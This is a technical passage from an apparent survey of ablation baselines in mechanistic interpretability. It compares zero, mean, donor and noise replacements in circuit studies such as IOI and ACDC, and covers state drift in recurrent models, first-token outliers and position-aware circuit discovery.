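| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, zero ablation gives a gap about nine times as large as the optimal constant does. The gap is five to six times as large with a random donor and three times as large with the mean. All four replacements delete the same information, so any gap beyond the optimal constant's is spoofing. Spoofing accounts for 89% of the median component's gap under zero ablation and 67% under mean ablation.

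The ranking results are less extreme. If the scores followed a bivariate normal distribution, two baselines with a rank correlation of 0.59 would put about 29% of component pairs in opposite orders. That share would be 18% at a correlation of 0.825 and 13% at 0.907.

The calculation for a linear readout explains part of this pattern. In that calculation, switching from the mean to a random donor doubles every gap without changing their order. In the table, the two baselines have almost the same rank correlation with the matched donor, and their shares differ by a factor of 1.9. Zero ablation adds the squared mean, which varies by component, so a head with a large constant output can rank highly even if it carries little information. But the linear calculation also implies that the mean is the optimal constant, which would make its share 100%. The measured share is 33%, so the nonlinear part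 of the readout evidently matters a lot.

The matched donor is a sensible yardstick but not ground truth. It deletes less information than the optimal constant and still produces a slightly larger gap, so it must add some spoofing. The results also cover only one small model and one kind of sentence.

### Noise or another name

An older dispute concerns random noise. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing, which adds noise to the vectors representing a prompt's key tokens and then copies clean activations back in to find which ones restore the answer. The corrupted run serves as the baseline, since it determines what every unrestored component computes.

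Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the key tokens with replacing them with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, they restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the last token of the subject. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. Meng and colleagues had concluded from this kind of evidence that these layers recall facts. With replacement tokens, the peak was barely visible. Noise made the peak two to five times higher, depending on how many layers they restored together. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, token replacement gave the sharper peak.

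They then ran 500 IOI prompts through GPT-2 Small and restored one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they scored effects by the probability of the right name, both methods found six of the 13 heads they were looking for, but not the same six:

| Type of head | Found with replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|
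| Name mover | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Duplicate token | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| S-Inhibition | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Negative name mover | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Induction | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

Noise also made head 10 in layer 0 appear harmful, although on clean prompts it helps by linking the second mention of the repeated name to the first. This head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy vectors directly, and its usual attention pattern mostly disappeared. Zhang and Nanda found similar damage in later layers. On clean prompts, the name movers give the right name an average attention weight of 0.58. After token replacement they behave in the same way with the two names swapped, but after noise they split their attention, with 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads recovered 104% of the logit difference lost to the corruption after token replacement, but only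 49% after noise. The noise had therefore disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information about the names.

Token replacement can also miss harmful heads when the metric is a probability. In the run with a replaced token, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower it by 0.03 at most. The threshold for detection was $0.003 - 2 \times 0.015 = -0.027$, so the test missed one negative name mover, which scored $-0.022$. Noise left the right name with a probability of 0.13, so restoring a harmful head could lower it further. The logit difference is not bounded at zero, and with it both methods detected both negative name movers. Conclusions about the sign of a head's effect can therefore depend on the combination of metric and baseline.

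The choice of donor also mattered. The comparison above changed only the second mention of the repeated name and missed most of the name movers. When Zhang and Nanda changed the first mention and the other name instead, almost every method found all three. Both experiments used matched donors, but their rankings differed greatly because the two donors remove different information.

Noise has since become less common. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that the model can still recover the right answer with slightly less noise than causal tracing originally used. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which investigates triggers that make a model change languages, still used noise in its main experiments. In six of ten test cases, the noisy runs produced repeated characters, code fragments or HTML tags instead of ordinary English. Such output can inflate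 the percentage of the difference between clean and corrupted scores that a patch appears to restore. Suppose the clean run scores 10 and a patched run scores 8. If the corrupted run scores 6, the patch has restored 50% of the difference, but if garbled output pushes the corrupted score down to 0, the same patched score counts as 80%. A second round of experiments replaced the noise with neutral words, which kept the model coherent. All the paper's structural claims held, so the choice of corruption put only the sizes of the effects in doubt.

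### Scoring a whole circuit

Researchers often test a circuit by keeping it intact and ablating the rest of the model. For IOI, the score is the percentage of the intact model's logit difference that remains. Wang and colleagues reported 87% for their circuit. They ablated whole heads using per-position means, and counted a head as part of the circuit only at the token positions where they thought it performed its function.

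Miller and colleagues changed these choices and measured the same circuit again. Replacing the means with donors lowered the score, but the difference was statistically clear only when they ablated whole heads, not individual connections between components. Ablating connections gave much higher scores than ablating heads. The version closest to Wang and colleagues' claim, with specific connections at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, meaning that the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the intact model did.

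Token positions also had a large effect. Ablating at every position, instead of following the positions in the circuit's description, consistently lowered the IOI score. Miller and colleagues also tested a circuit that completes variable names in Python documentation, in a small four-layer transformer. Taking positions into account gave this circuit low scores, which suggests that its heads matter at positions its description leaves out. When they ablated connections in this circuit, using means instead of donors made a large difference. Its discoverers would have trusted the circuit less if they had ablated connections with donors, and more if they had done so with means.

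The IOI score also depended on the number of prompts used to compute the mean, rising steadily as Miller and colleagues added more. This fits the linear calculation, in which averaging over more donors reduces the damage from ablation. Wang and colleagues had used only about seven examples per sentence template.

Even the order of averaging changed the result. Suppose the intact model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.4. Averaging the differences before dividing gives $3.4/4.1$, or 83%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 400%, which average 238%. Real prompts with tiny intact differences produced outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore have a good average score but fit few individual prompts well.

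The largest change was in the circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays, in Pythia 2.8B. Its accuracy fell to 0% when Miller and colleagues switched from means to donors. As the previous section explained, the donors push the model towards a wrong sport, and ablating the entire model with them also gives 0%, so by this test the circuit is no better than no model. The original researchers only wanted to locate where the model recalls the sport, and neither score refutes their conclusion. The drop does show how misleading it would be to compare one circuit's score under means with another's under donors.

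Such comparisons are easy to make by accident. Miller and colleagues tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies, and no two were the same.

### Cases where zeros did better

Most of the evidence so far counts against zero ablation, but there are exceptions. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that searches for circuits. It works backwards from the model's output, ablating each connection in turn. If removing a connection raises the KL divergence from the intact model by less than a chosen threshold, the algorithm leaves it out permanently.

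They compared the results with known circuits by measuring the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 if the algorithm separates the circuit's connections perfectly from the others and about 0.5 if it guesses. Besides the IOI and Python tasks, they used a "greater-than" task, where GPT-2 Small has to continue "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. They also used two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, one that computes what proportion of the letters so far are "x" and one that reverses a list. For these compiled models, they measured the error in the output instead of the KL divergence.

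| Task | Matched or random donor | Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Python documentation | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| Proportion of "x" (compiled) | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.200 | 1.000 |

Donors did better on all three tasks that used trained models, while zeros recovered both compiled programs perfectly. The compiled programs have known circuits, but as the previous section explained, Miller and colleagues traced the perfect result to a reference circuit that had itself been defined with zeros. In the proportion program, one connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every input, so a donor leaves this information unchanged and the algorithm drops the connection. Zero removes the information, so the algorithm keeps the connection. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether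 position information counts as part of the task.

However, Conmy and colleagues describe randomising the position information in their corrupted inputs, because the algorithm would otherwise miss components that depend only on position. Their donor scores were still low, so there may have been other causes as well, even though the discrepancy disappeared when Miller and colleagues redefined the reference circuit.

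The results for the trained models have a similar weakness, but in favor of donors. Researchers found the Python, greater-than and IOI circuits using donors or means, so a search with donors has an advantage in matching those circuits. The comparison shows that the two baselines pick out different connections, but it is weaker evidence about which set is correct.

Zeros also did better on an induction task, where a model has to continue "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Conmy and colleagues tried three algorithms, and zeros generally produced circuits with lower loss for all three. They suggest that zeros might do more damage to components that harm performance on the task. However, zeros also gave lower loss in networks with shuffled weights, which have no real induction circuit to find. Two of the algorithms improved the shuffled networks' scores with zeros, which suggests they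 were prone to finding circuits that do not exist. Low loss is therefore poor evidence that zeros located the mechanism.

On the Python task, zeros were clearly worse than donors. At the same threshold, the search kept 177 connections with zeros and 98 with donors. The circuit found with zeros gave wrong variable names higher logits than correct ones, with a logit difference of $-2.9$. The circuit found with donors had a logit difference of 0.32, close to the intact model's 0.48.

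### Newer models

Much of this history comes from GPT-2, and a 2026 comparison on more recent models found far better agreement between baselines. Li and Subramani studied circuits for six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. They ran their main experiments with zeros, then repeated them with per-position means over altered versions of the prompts. In each model, they ablated each task's circuit and measured how much accuracy fell on each of the six tasks. Across these 180 cases, the drops under the two baselines had a correlation of 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLP blocks, and 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of individual neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons.

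Their conclusions also held under both baselines. With their main selection method, circuits of heads and MLP blocks were not specific to a task. Under zero ablation, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and under mean ablation the difference was 1.6 points. Neuron circuits were much more specific, with differences of 29 points under zero ablation and 36 under mean ablation. Some individual results did change with the baseline. For example, with the second selection method, the share of accuracy that one of the Llama models lost to ablating the neuron circuits, beyond the loss from ablating random neurons, fell from 0.49 with zeros to 0.36 with means.

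The selection method mattered more than the baseline. On average, the circuits the two methods found for the same task shared only 23% of their combined heads and MLP blocks. The circuits the main method found for two different tasks shared 56%.

This agreement may not generalise far. Li and Subramani chose the circuits before they compared zeros with means, and both selection methods relied on differences between a prompt and its altered version. The experiment therefore does not show that a search using zeros would find the same components as one using means. They also ablated whole sets of components and measured accuracy, a coarse score. A set can have the same total effect under both baselines even if the effects of its individual members differ. Zero may also be a more typical activation value in newer models. The study of grammatical units in the previous section found close agreement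 between zeros and means in five recent model families, whose mean activations were near zero, but much less agreement in GPT-2.

In a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, the choice of baseline still changed which attention head appeared to drive a feature. The feature was a direction in the model's activations that responds to the second occurrence of a repeated phrase. Zeroing head 3 of layer 12 cut the feature's activation by 57%, and the next largest effect in the layer was 19%, from head 0. Mean-ablating head 3 instead raised the activation by 7%. The largest effect under mean ablation was a 14% increase from head 2, which had almost no effect when zeroed. A different feature fell by about 30% under both baselines when head 6 was ablated. The experiment covered one layer of one model and did not test donors, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But it suggests that the high correlation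 for whole circuits gives little assurance that the baselines will give similar results for a single head and a single feature.

### Effects measured one at a time

Even if every baseline agreed about a head, its measured effect might still change once another head has changed, and ablating one component at a time cannot show whether it would. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, analyse this problem by asking which combinations of internal values an experiment reaches.

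Take two components whose outputs are single numbers, $a$ and $b$. Both are 0 in the intact run, and the second component normally copies the first, so $b=a$. Here are two candidate accounts of how the model's output depends on them:

$$y_1 = a + b, \qquad y_2 = a + b + a(b-a)$$

If we set the first component to 2, the second recomputes and also becomes 2, so both accounts predict 4. If we set only the second component to 3, the first stays at 0 and both accounts predict 3. But if we set $a=2$ and $b=3$ together, the first account predicts 5 and the second predicts 7.

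Trying more baselines for the second component does not help, because the first stays at 0 and the extra term is zero whether the second gets zero, a mean or a donor's value. Agreement between baselines in such a test is therefore no evidence that the two components act independently.

The problem gets worse with more components. If the output can be any cubic polynomial of the components' outputs, it has 10 coefficients when there are two components. Ablating them one at a time determines at most 7 combinations of these coefficients, leaving at least 30% of the possibilities undetermined. With five components there are 56 coefficients and at most 16 constraints, leaving at least 71% undetermined. These figures assume that each component passes its output on linearly. In the same idealised setting, Kadu and colleagues prove that a connection through a softmax or a sigmoid gate hides no polynomial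 interaction.

Trained models fall between these extremes. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs in GPT-2 Small, Qwen3-8B and the hybrid Qwen3.5-9B. Ablating one component at a time never completely hid a cubic interaction. But in 171 of the runs, the interaction their analysis predicted had a mean square more than ten times as large when they changed both components together as when they ablated one at a time.

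They also tested directly whether effects add up. Let $Y(u,v)$ be the output when the first component has value $u$ and the second has value $v$, and let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be their original values. The test calculates

$$T = Y(u,v) - Y(u,b_0) - Y(a_0,v) + Y(a_0,b_0)$$

which is zero if replacing the second component has the same effect whether or not the first has changed. For S-Inhibition heads and name movers in the IOI circuit, the typical size of $T$ was 2.62% of the name mover's usual effect in the median run. The largest single discrepancy in a run had a median of 17.4%. A preregistered repeat on 24 new prompts met both of its criteria for a small $T$ in all eight sentence templates, though the comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive because most of their values were too close to numerical noise.

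This is somewhat reassuring for anyone who wants to combine the measured effects of these heads, but the test fixes the name mover's output by hand. It therefore leaves out the main way S-Inhibition heads are thought to influence name movers, which is by changing where the name movers attend.

Kadu and colleagues also found that one of their results depended heavily on the range of values they tested. In their first comparison, 105 of the 185 runs seemed to contain interactions that ablating one component revealed better than changing both. The single-component experiments had included values up to 1.5 times as far from the original as the donor's, while the joint experiments stopped at the donor's value. When they gave both experiments the same range, the number fell to 9. Zeros, means and donors can also lie at very different distances from the activation they replace, so part of any disagreement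 between them may reflect how far each one moves it.

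## Why an average over positions may describe no moment

In a recurrent model, the distance between a baseline and the activation it replaces also depends on position, because the state starts empty and fills up as the model processes text.

### How a state drifts

Consider a state that is a single number. At each step it keeps a fraction $a$ of its old value and adds an input:

$$h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

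Unrolling this gives $h_t = x_t + a x_{t-1} + \dots + a^{t-1}x_1$. Suppose the inputs are independent, with mean $m$ and variance $s^2$. The means add up, and so do the variances, except that multiplying an input by $a^j$ multiplies its variance by $a^{2j}$. The state at step $t$ therefore has mean and variance

$$\mu_t = m\,\frac{1-a^t}{1-a}, \qquad \sigma_t^2 = s^2\,\frac{1-a^{2t}}{1-a^2}$$

With $a = 0.99$ and $m = s = 1$, the expected state climbs towards 100. The pooled mean, its average over 500 steps, is 80.3.

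| | Step 10 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected state | 9.6 | 99.3 |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Distance to the pooled mean, in standard deviations | 23 | 2.7 |
| Distance to zero, in standard deviations | 3.2 | 14 |
| Squared error with the per-position mean | 9.2 | 50 |
| Squared error with the pooled mean | 5,017 | 412 |
| Squared error with zero | 101 | 9,919 |

The errors follow from the earlier result for a linear readout, where replacing $h_t$ with a constant $b$ produces an error of $\sigma_t^2 + (\mu_t - b)^2$. Only $\sigma_t^2$ reflects information about the text, and it is 5.5 times as large at step 500 as at step 10. The pooled mean reverses that order and makes the early ablation look 12 times as damaging as the late one. A zero baseline gets the order right but makes the late ablation look 99 times as damaging as the early one. A researcher who used either baseline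 to find when the state matters most would mostly be measuring $(\mu_t - b)^2$. Averaged over all 500 steps, the error is 45 with the per-position mean and 643 with the pooled mean, so drift accounts for 93% of the pooled mean's error.

The pooled mean describes this state well around step 162, when the expected value passes 80.3. But real states have many entries with different decay rates. An entry with $a = 0.999$ doesn't reach its own pooled mean until about step 240, and at step 162 that mean is still more than five standard deviations too high. The vector of pooled means therefore doesn't match the expected state at any step.

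The size of the problem depends on $a$ and $m$. With $a = 0.9$, the state settles within a few dozen steps, so only the start of the text is affected. With $m = 0$, the expected state is always zero, so both kinds of mean are zero and only the spread changes. Similarly, an attention head that weights all earlier tokens equally outputs an average of $t$ values, so its mean stays at $m$ while its variance falls as $s^2/t$. The pooled mean matches this head's expected output at every step, but a donor's output from step 10 would have 100 times the variance of the head's normal output at step 1,000.

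### Drift in trained models

The states of trained state-space models do drift, although published measurements mostly concern the state's size, not its mean. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models*, followed the state of a Mamba-2 model with 130 million parameters. As in the derivation, the state starts at zero, and they assume that the distribution of tokens hardly changes after the first few. The standard deviation across all entries of the state was almost twice as large at position 8,192 as at position 2,048, where the training texts ended. Particular layers and heads caused the change, so a pooled mean might be accurate for one head and badly wrong for another.

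Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Modulation*, measured the norm (overall length) of the state in each layer of a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters. These are the largest norms they found, on mathematical texts (ProofPile) and on books (PG19):

| Tokens processed | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofPile | 131 | 175 | 893 | 1,331 | 1,142 | 1,158 |
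| PG19 | 159 | 161 | 166 | 876 | 1,241 | 1,243 |

Most of the growth happened beyond the model's training length of 2,048 tokens. Between 1K and 2K tokens, the largest norm rose by a third on ProofPile and by about 1% on PG19, so drift may be small in an experiment that stays within the training length and skips the opening tokens. The largest norm also jumped at different lengths in the two datasets. At 4K tokens, it was more than five times as high on ProofPile as on PG19. If the means behave like the norms, a per-position mean taken from one kind of text could be badly wrong for the other.

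This growth isn't inevitable. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu briefly trained their model further, starting each text from the final state of a different text. The resulting states were larger at almost every position, but their spread no longer changed much after position 2,048. The site of the ablation also matters. *Stuffed Mamba* (2024) found that the memory of Mamba-2's short convolution stays far more stable than the recurrent state, because only the last four tokens contribute to the convolution's memory.

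In transformers, the amount of drift varies by model. *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* measures the size of the position-only part of an activation relative to the whole activation, after subtracting the global mean from both. On web text, this ratio averaged 0.84 across the layers of GPT-2, 0.30 in BLOOM and 0.14 in Llama 2. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every token before the first layer, whereas Llama 2 applies position information only inside its attention layers. Within GPT-2, the ratio fell from 1.0 at the input to below 0.1 after the last layer. Switching from a pooled to a per-position mean should therefore matter much more in GPT-2's early layers than anywhere in Llama 2.

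Activations change with position in ways that even a correct mean at every position would not capture. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) estimated how many dimensions the activations fill at each position in two language models. The number rose steadily with position, but stayed nearly flat for an artificial signal with constant statistics. Correlations between an activation and earlier ones also varied with position.

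### First tokens, boundaries and padding

Many transformer language models produce very large activations on the first token. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to a single layer, whose MLP block raises that token's activations to hundreds or thousands of times those of other tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that in LLaMA3 8B, the norm of the beginning-of-text token is about 1,000 times the usual size. Removing what the first layer's MLP adds to that token kept its norm to no more than twice that of the others.

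One token with a very large activation can distort an average over hundreds. Suppose an activation is 1,000 at the first position and averages 1 at the other 499. The pooled mean is then 3.0, three times too high for almost every token and over 300 times too low for the first. In texts of 10,000 tokens the mean would be 1.1, so long contexts reduce the distortion of the average, but the first token still gets a value about 900 times too small. The sequence mean has the same problem.

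The usual remedy is to leave out the first position, as *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* does in all its measurements, but this isn't always enough. *House of Cards* (2024) found that when a text has no beginning-of-text token, Mistral-7B's huge activations occur at the first full stop. Adding the token at the start moves them there, and inserting it after the first full stop produces them at both the full stop and the token. Datasets that pack several documents into one sequence, each with its own beginning-of-text token, could therefore have outliers anywhere. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) found the outliers in Gemma-7B and two Gemma 2 models only when the token was present. A mean from texts with the token is thus a poor baseline for prompts without it.

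Ordinary sentence boundaries seem to matter much less. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) found that in Llama 3.2 3B, the dimensions that carry the huge activations have values only 1.2 to 1.8 times higher at the edges of phrases and sentences.

First tokens may also have an unusual influence on later positions in state-space models. Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics*, unrolled the layers of Falcon-Mamba-7B into sums over earlier tokens and examined the weight on each one. The first token's share grew with depth and dominated the final layers, much like an attention sink in a transformer. They also proved, for a simplified model, that later tokens' representations converge towards the first token's direction or its opposite. These results don't establish that the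 first token's own activations are unusually large. A mean will preserve some of the first token's influence if every text begins with the same token, but will blur it if the first tokens differ.

Padding can distort even a per-position mean. Suppose half the texts in a batch have 500 tokens and the other half have 100, preceded by 400 padding tokens that the recurrence skips. In the earlier example, column 410 of the batch holds states of about 98.4 from the long texts and 9.6 from the short ones, which are only at their tenth token. Their average is 54, which is far from both. The experimenter has to count positions from each text's first real token. If the model clears its state between packed documents, the count also has to restart at each boundary.

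The mean also fits poorly on sequences longer than those used to compute it. For an entry with $a = 0.999$, the pooled mean over texts of 2,048 tokens is 575. By step 8,192 the expected state is 1,000 with a standard deviation of 22, so the pooled mean is 19 standard deviations too low. There is no per-position mean for that step, and reusing the last available one, 871, still leaves the replacement almost six standard deviations too low.

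### Per-position and banded means

Where enough texts of the right length exist, a per-position mean removes the drift term completely, and it doesn't need many. At step 500 of the example, the earlier formula for averaged donors gives a penalty of 100 for an average over one text and 51 for an average over a hundred, compared with 412 for even a perfectly estimated pooled mean.

Storage is a bigger obstacle. Storing a mean for each of 10,000 positions takes about 82 million numbers for one Mamba-2 head with a 128-by-64 state, and every layer has many heads. Long texts are also scarcer than short ones, so the means get noisier at the later positions, where long-context experiments need them.

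One compromise is to compute a mean for each band of positions. With ten bands of 50 steps, the average drift error in the example falls from 598 to 20. The bands should be narrower at the start, where the state changes fastest. At step 10, the mean over the first 50 steps is four standard deviations too high, while the mean over the first ten is 1.4 standard deviations too low. Li and Janson's scheme also treats early positions more finely, with a separate constant for each early position and one shared constant for the rest. Bands should work well for GPT-2, because its per-position means change smoothly from one position to the next and occupy only about 11 of 768 dimensions. It is unclear whether the means of recurrent states change as smoothly, particularly if new documents reset the states.

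### Aligning by role

Tokens at the same position in two texts can play different roles. The seventh token may be the subject of one sentence and a comma in another, so the mean at position 7 describes neither. Many experiments avoid this by using sentences built from one template, so that each position has the same grammatical role in every sentence.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, used sentences like "The key to the cabinet", which the model should continue with "is", and "The keys to the cabinet", which it should continue with "are". They restricted the vocabulary to single-token nouns and verbs and named positions by role, such as subject, preposition and prediction. To test whether a component was necessary, they replaced its activation with an average over sentences from the same template. To test whether it could change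 the verb on its own, they swapped in its activation from the paired sentence. In a Pythia model with a billion parameters, 18 neurons and one attention head carried most of the agreement signal. The drawback is that each sentence structure needs its own averages, so Yao and colleagues computed new ones for structures such as relative clauses.

Donor states must also come from the same step as the states they replace. In the recurrence example, the squared difference between a state and a random donor from the same step averages $2\sigma_t^2$, or 18 at step 10. If the donor state came from step 500 instead, the average would be about 8,100. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) accordingly copies each state into the corresponding position of the other run.

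In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that teach Gemma 2 2B a task through examples, such as a list of countries with their capitals, and aligned donors to these prompts by role. Each donor prompt replaced every example's input and output with random words but kept the separators and the number of tokens in each slot. This let them cut the flow of information between two slots by replacing the keys and values that one received from the other. When they left open only the routes within each example, from the examples' answers to the end of the prompt, and from the final question to the end, the model kept at least 85% of its accuracy on three tasks but less than 60% on the other two, capitals and capitalising words. With ten examples, reopening routes between examples brought all five tasks to at least 90%.

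Using the same donors, Bakalova and colleagues reached a different conclusion about separators than earlier researchers had with zero ablation. The earlier researchers zeroed the routes through the separators, saw performance fall, and inferred that these routes carry information about the examples' inputs. Bakalova and colleagues found that the separators needed to supply little more than the presence of a template, which their donors preserve and zeros remove. They caution that both findings could be correct, because the earlier work used the word "label" as its separator and theirs used punctuation.

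### Position-aware circuit discovery

Researchers also pool over positions after the ablation, when they add up effects to decide which components belong in a circuit. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two errors this can cause. A connection that helps at one position and hurts at another may have a total effect near zero and be left out of the circuit. A connection with small effects everywhere may also outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

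Both errors were measured in GPT-2 Small on the indirect object identification task. When positive and negative effects could cancel across positions, 17.1% of the top 1% of connections differed from those found by adding absolute values. In the control, which applied one method to different subsets of the data, 3.9% differed. Ranking connections by their largest effect at any position, instead of their total, changed 17.5% of the top 1%, against 3.6% for the control.

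Their method scores each connection separately at each position. Running the model once per connection would take too long, so they estimate the effect of a replacement from the gradient. If a connection carries $z$ in the original run and $z^*$ in the donor's, the estimated change in the metric $M$ is

$$(z^* - z)^\top \nabla M$$

where the gradient is with respect to the input of the receiving component. Attention also connects different positions. For those connections, the method replaces one key, value or query vector, recomputes the head's output, and multiplies the change in that output by the gradient.

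For prompts of different length, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans, which they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" could be the subject span. In another prompt "Black Plague" fills the same span with more tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Score every connection between actual tokens in every prompt.
2. Add up the scores that fall between the same two spans, then average over prompts.
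3. Build one circuit over spans, starting at the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring connection that leads into it.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, translate each span back into that prompt's tokens and ablate all connections outside the circuit.

A language model can write and apply the schema, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so reliably enough. The circuits improved when it also received a list of the tokens that most affected the target model's answer, and they then matched that model's behaviour about as well as circuits based on human schemas. On the year-completion task in GPT-2 Small, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer connections.

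All prompts must have the same spans in the same order, so Haklay and colleagues had to analyse prompts that begin "Mary and John" separately from those that begin "John and Mary" when John is the repeated name. Effects can also cancel when scores are added up within a span, which brings back some of the original problem when spans are long. The number of position pairs grows with the square of the prompt's length, from 210 for 20 tokens to about 50 million for 10,000. So far, the method has been used on short prompts in transformers.

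A schema also does not determine which baseline to use. Haklay and colleagues used matched donors for most tasks, but for a test of gender bias in pronouns they used a mean over 16 prompts covering all four combinations of pronoun and stereotype, because any single donor would have revealed only part of the circuit. Recording positions has not become standard either. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) compared 75 circuits from five models without distinguishing positions, and they list this as a limit of their conclusions.

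### Replacements that depend on the past

Researchers who explain predictions from time series, such as a patient's heart rate and blood pressure, face the same problem when they replace inputs instead of activations. A constant such as zero may be impossible at a given moment, or, as *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) points out, the classifier may have learned to associate it with one of the classes. Many methods therefore choose a replacement that fits the surrounding values. *CoLaX* (2026) draws a straight line across the missing segment, which avoids artificial jumps at its edges. This is reasonable for a classifier that receives the complete series, but in a language model, a line that ends at a later activation would leak information from later positions, as the sequence mean does.

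Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, use only the past. They train a generator to predict the next measurements from earlier ones, and score a set of measurements $S$ at time $t$ by how much of the latest change in the model's prediction it explains:

$$I(S,t) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1})\big) - \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y \mid X_{0:t}) \,\|\, p(y \mid X_{0:t-1}, x_{S,t})\big)$$

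For the last term, they keep the measurements in $S$, draw the others from the generator many times, and average the model's predictions.

On artificial data whose statistics change over time, this method located the important measurements with an area under the ROC curve of 0.798. Replacing measurements with draws from their pooled distribution scored 0.554, and replacing them with uniform random values scored 0.538, both close to guessing. On a simpler task, where a single spike determined the answer, the three methods scored 0.968, 0.942 and 0.943, and the pooled draws did better on a second measure of accuracy. The method's advantage seems to depend on how complex the dynamics are, and some of it may also come from its formula, which the simpler methods did not use. *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Predictions* (2021) extends the idea to delayed effects by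 replacing a whole window with values generated from what came before it.

Conditional replacement answers a different question from independent replacement, and researchers disagree about which is right. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) gives a case where the second measurement is always a fixed multiple of the first. In a version with equal measurements, compare the models

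$$f_1 = x_2, \qquad f_3 = x_2 + (x_2 - x_1)$$

They agree on every real input because the bracket is always zero. If both measurements are 2 and we replace $x_1$ with 0, $f_1$ stays at 2 while $f_3$ jumps to 4. The paper counts this jump as an error because it depends on an input that never occurs. KernelSHAP, a common attribution method, produced this error. But if we replace $x_1$ only with values consistent with $x_2$, the output never changes, so $x_1$ would get no importance even in a model that used $x_1$ alone. That would be the more serious mistake for someone studying a network's internal mechanism.

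The recurrence example shows how much a conditional replacement leaves in place. Replace the state with its expected value given the state $k$ steps earlier, $a^k h_{t-k} + m(1-a^k)/(1-a)$. The squared error is then

$$s^2\,\frac{1-a^{2k}}{1-a^2}$$

This is 1 for $k=1$, 9.2 for $k=10$ and 44 for $k=100$ at every step. With $k=1$ the ablation removes only what the newest token added. With $k=t$ it starts from the empty state and becomes the per-position mean. An experimenter can therefore choose how much of the past to remove without any penalty from drift.

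In a trained model, the generator would have to predict activations from earlier ones, and a good generator might leave very little to remove. Lubana and colleagues found that combinations of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current activation. This figure probably overstates how predictable the current activation is, because they chose the best combination after observing it.

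## Ablating a state for one step, a window or the whole sequence

A recurrent layer passes its state to the next step, so an experimenter ablating the state must also choose how long the ablation lasts. They can overwrite the state once and let the model continue from the altered value, overwrite it at every step in a window, or clamp it for the whole sequence. With the same baseline, a component can look essential when clamped but irrelevant when replaced only once.

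### How one edit spreads

Take the state from the previous section, $h_t = a h_{t-1} + x_t$, and add $d$ to it at step $s$. Each later step multiplies the change by $a$ and adds the same input as before, so at step $T$ the change is

$$a^{T-s}\,d$$

If a state is multiplied by $a$ at each step, half of a change to it remains after $\ln 0.5/\ln a$ steps, which is about 69 steps for $a = 0.99$ and 7 for $a = 0.9$. After 100 steps, 37% of the change remains for $a = 0.99$, but only 0.003% for $a = 0.9$. If a researcher ablates both states at step 400 and scores the output at step 500, the state with $a = 0.9$ will look unimportant even if the model depended on it heavily at step 410.

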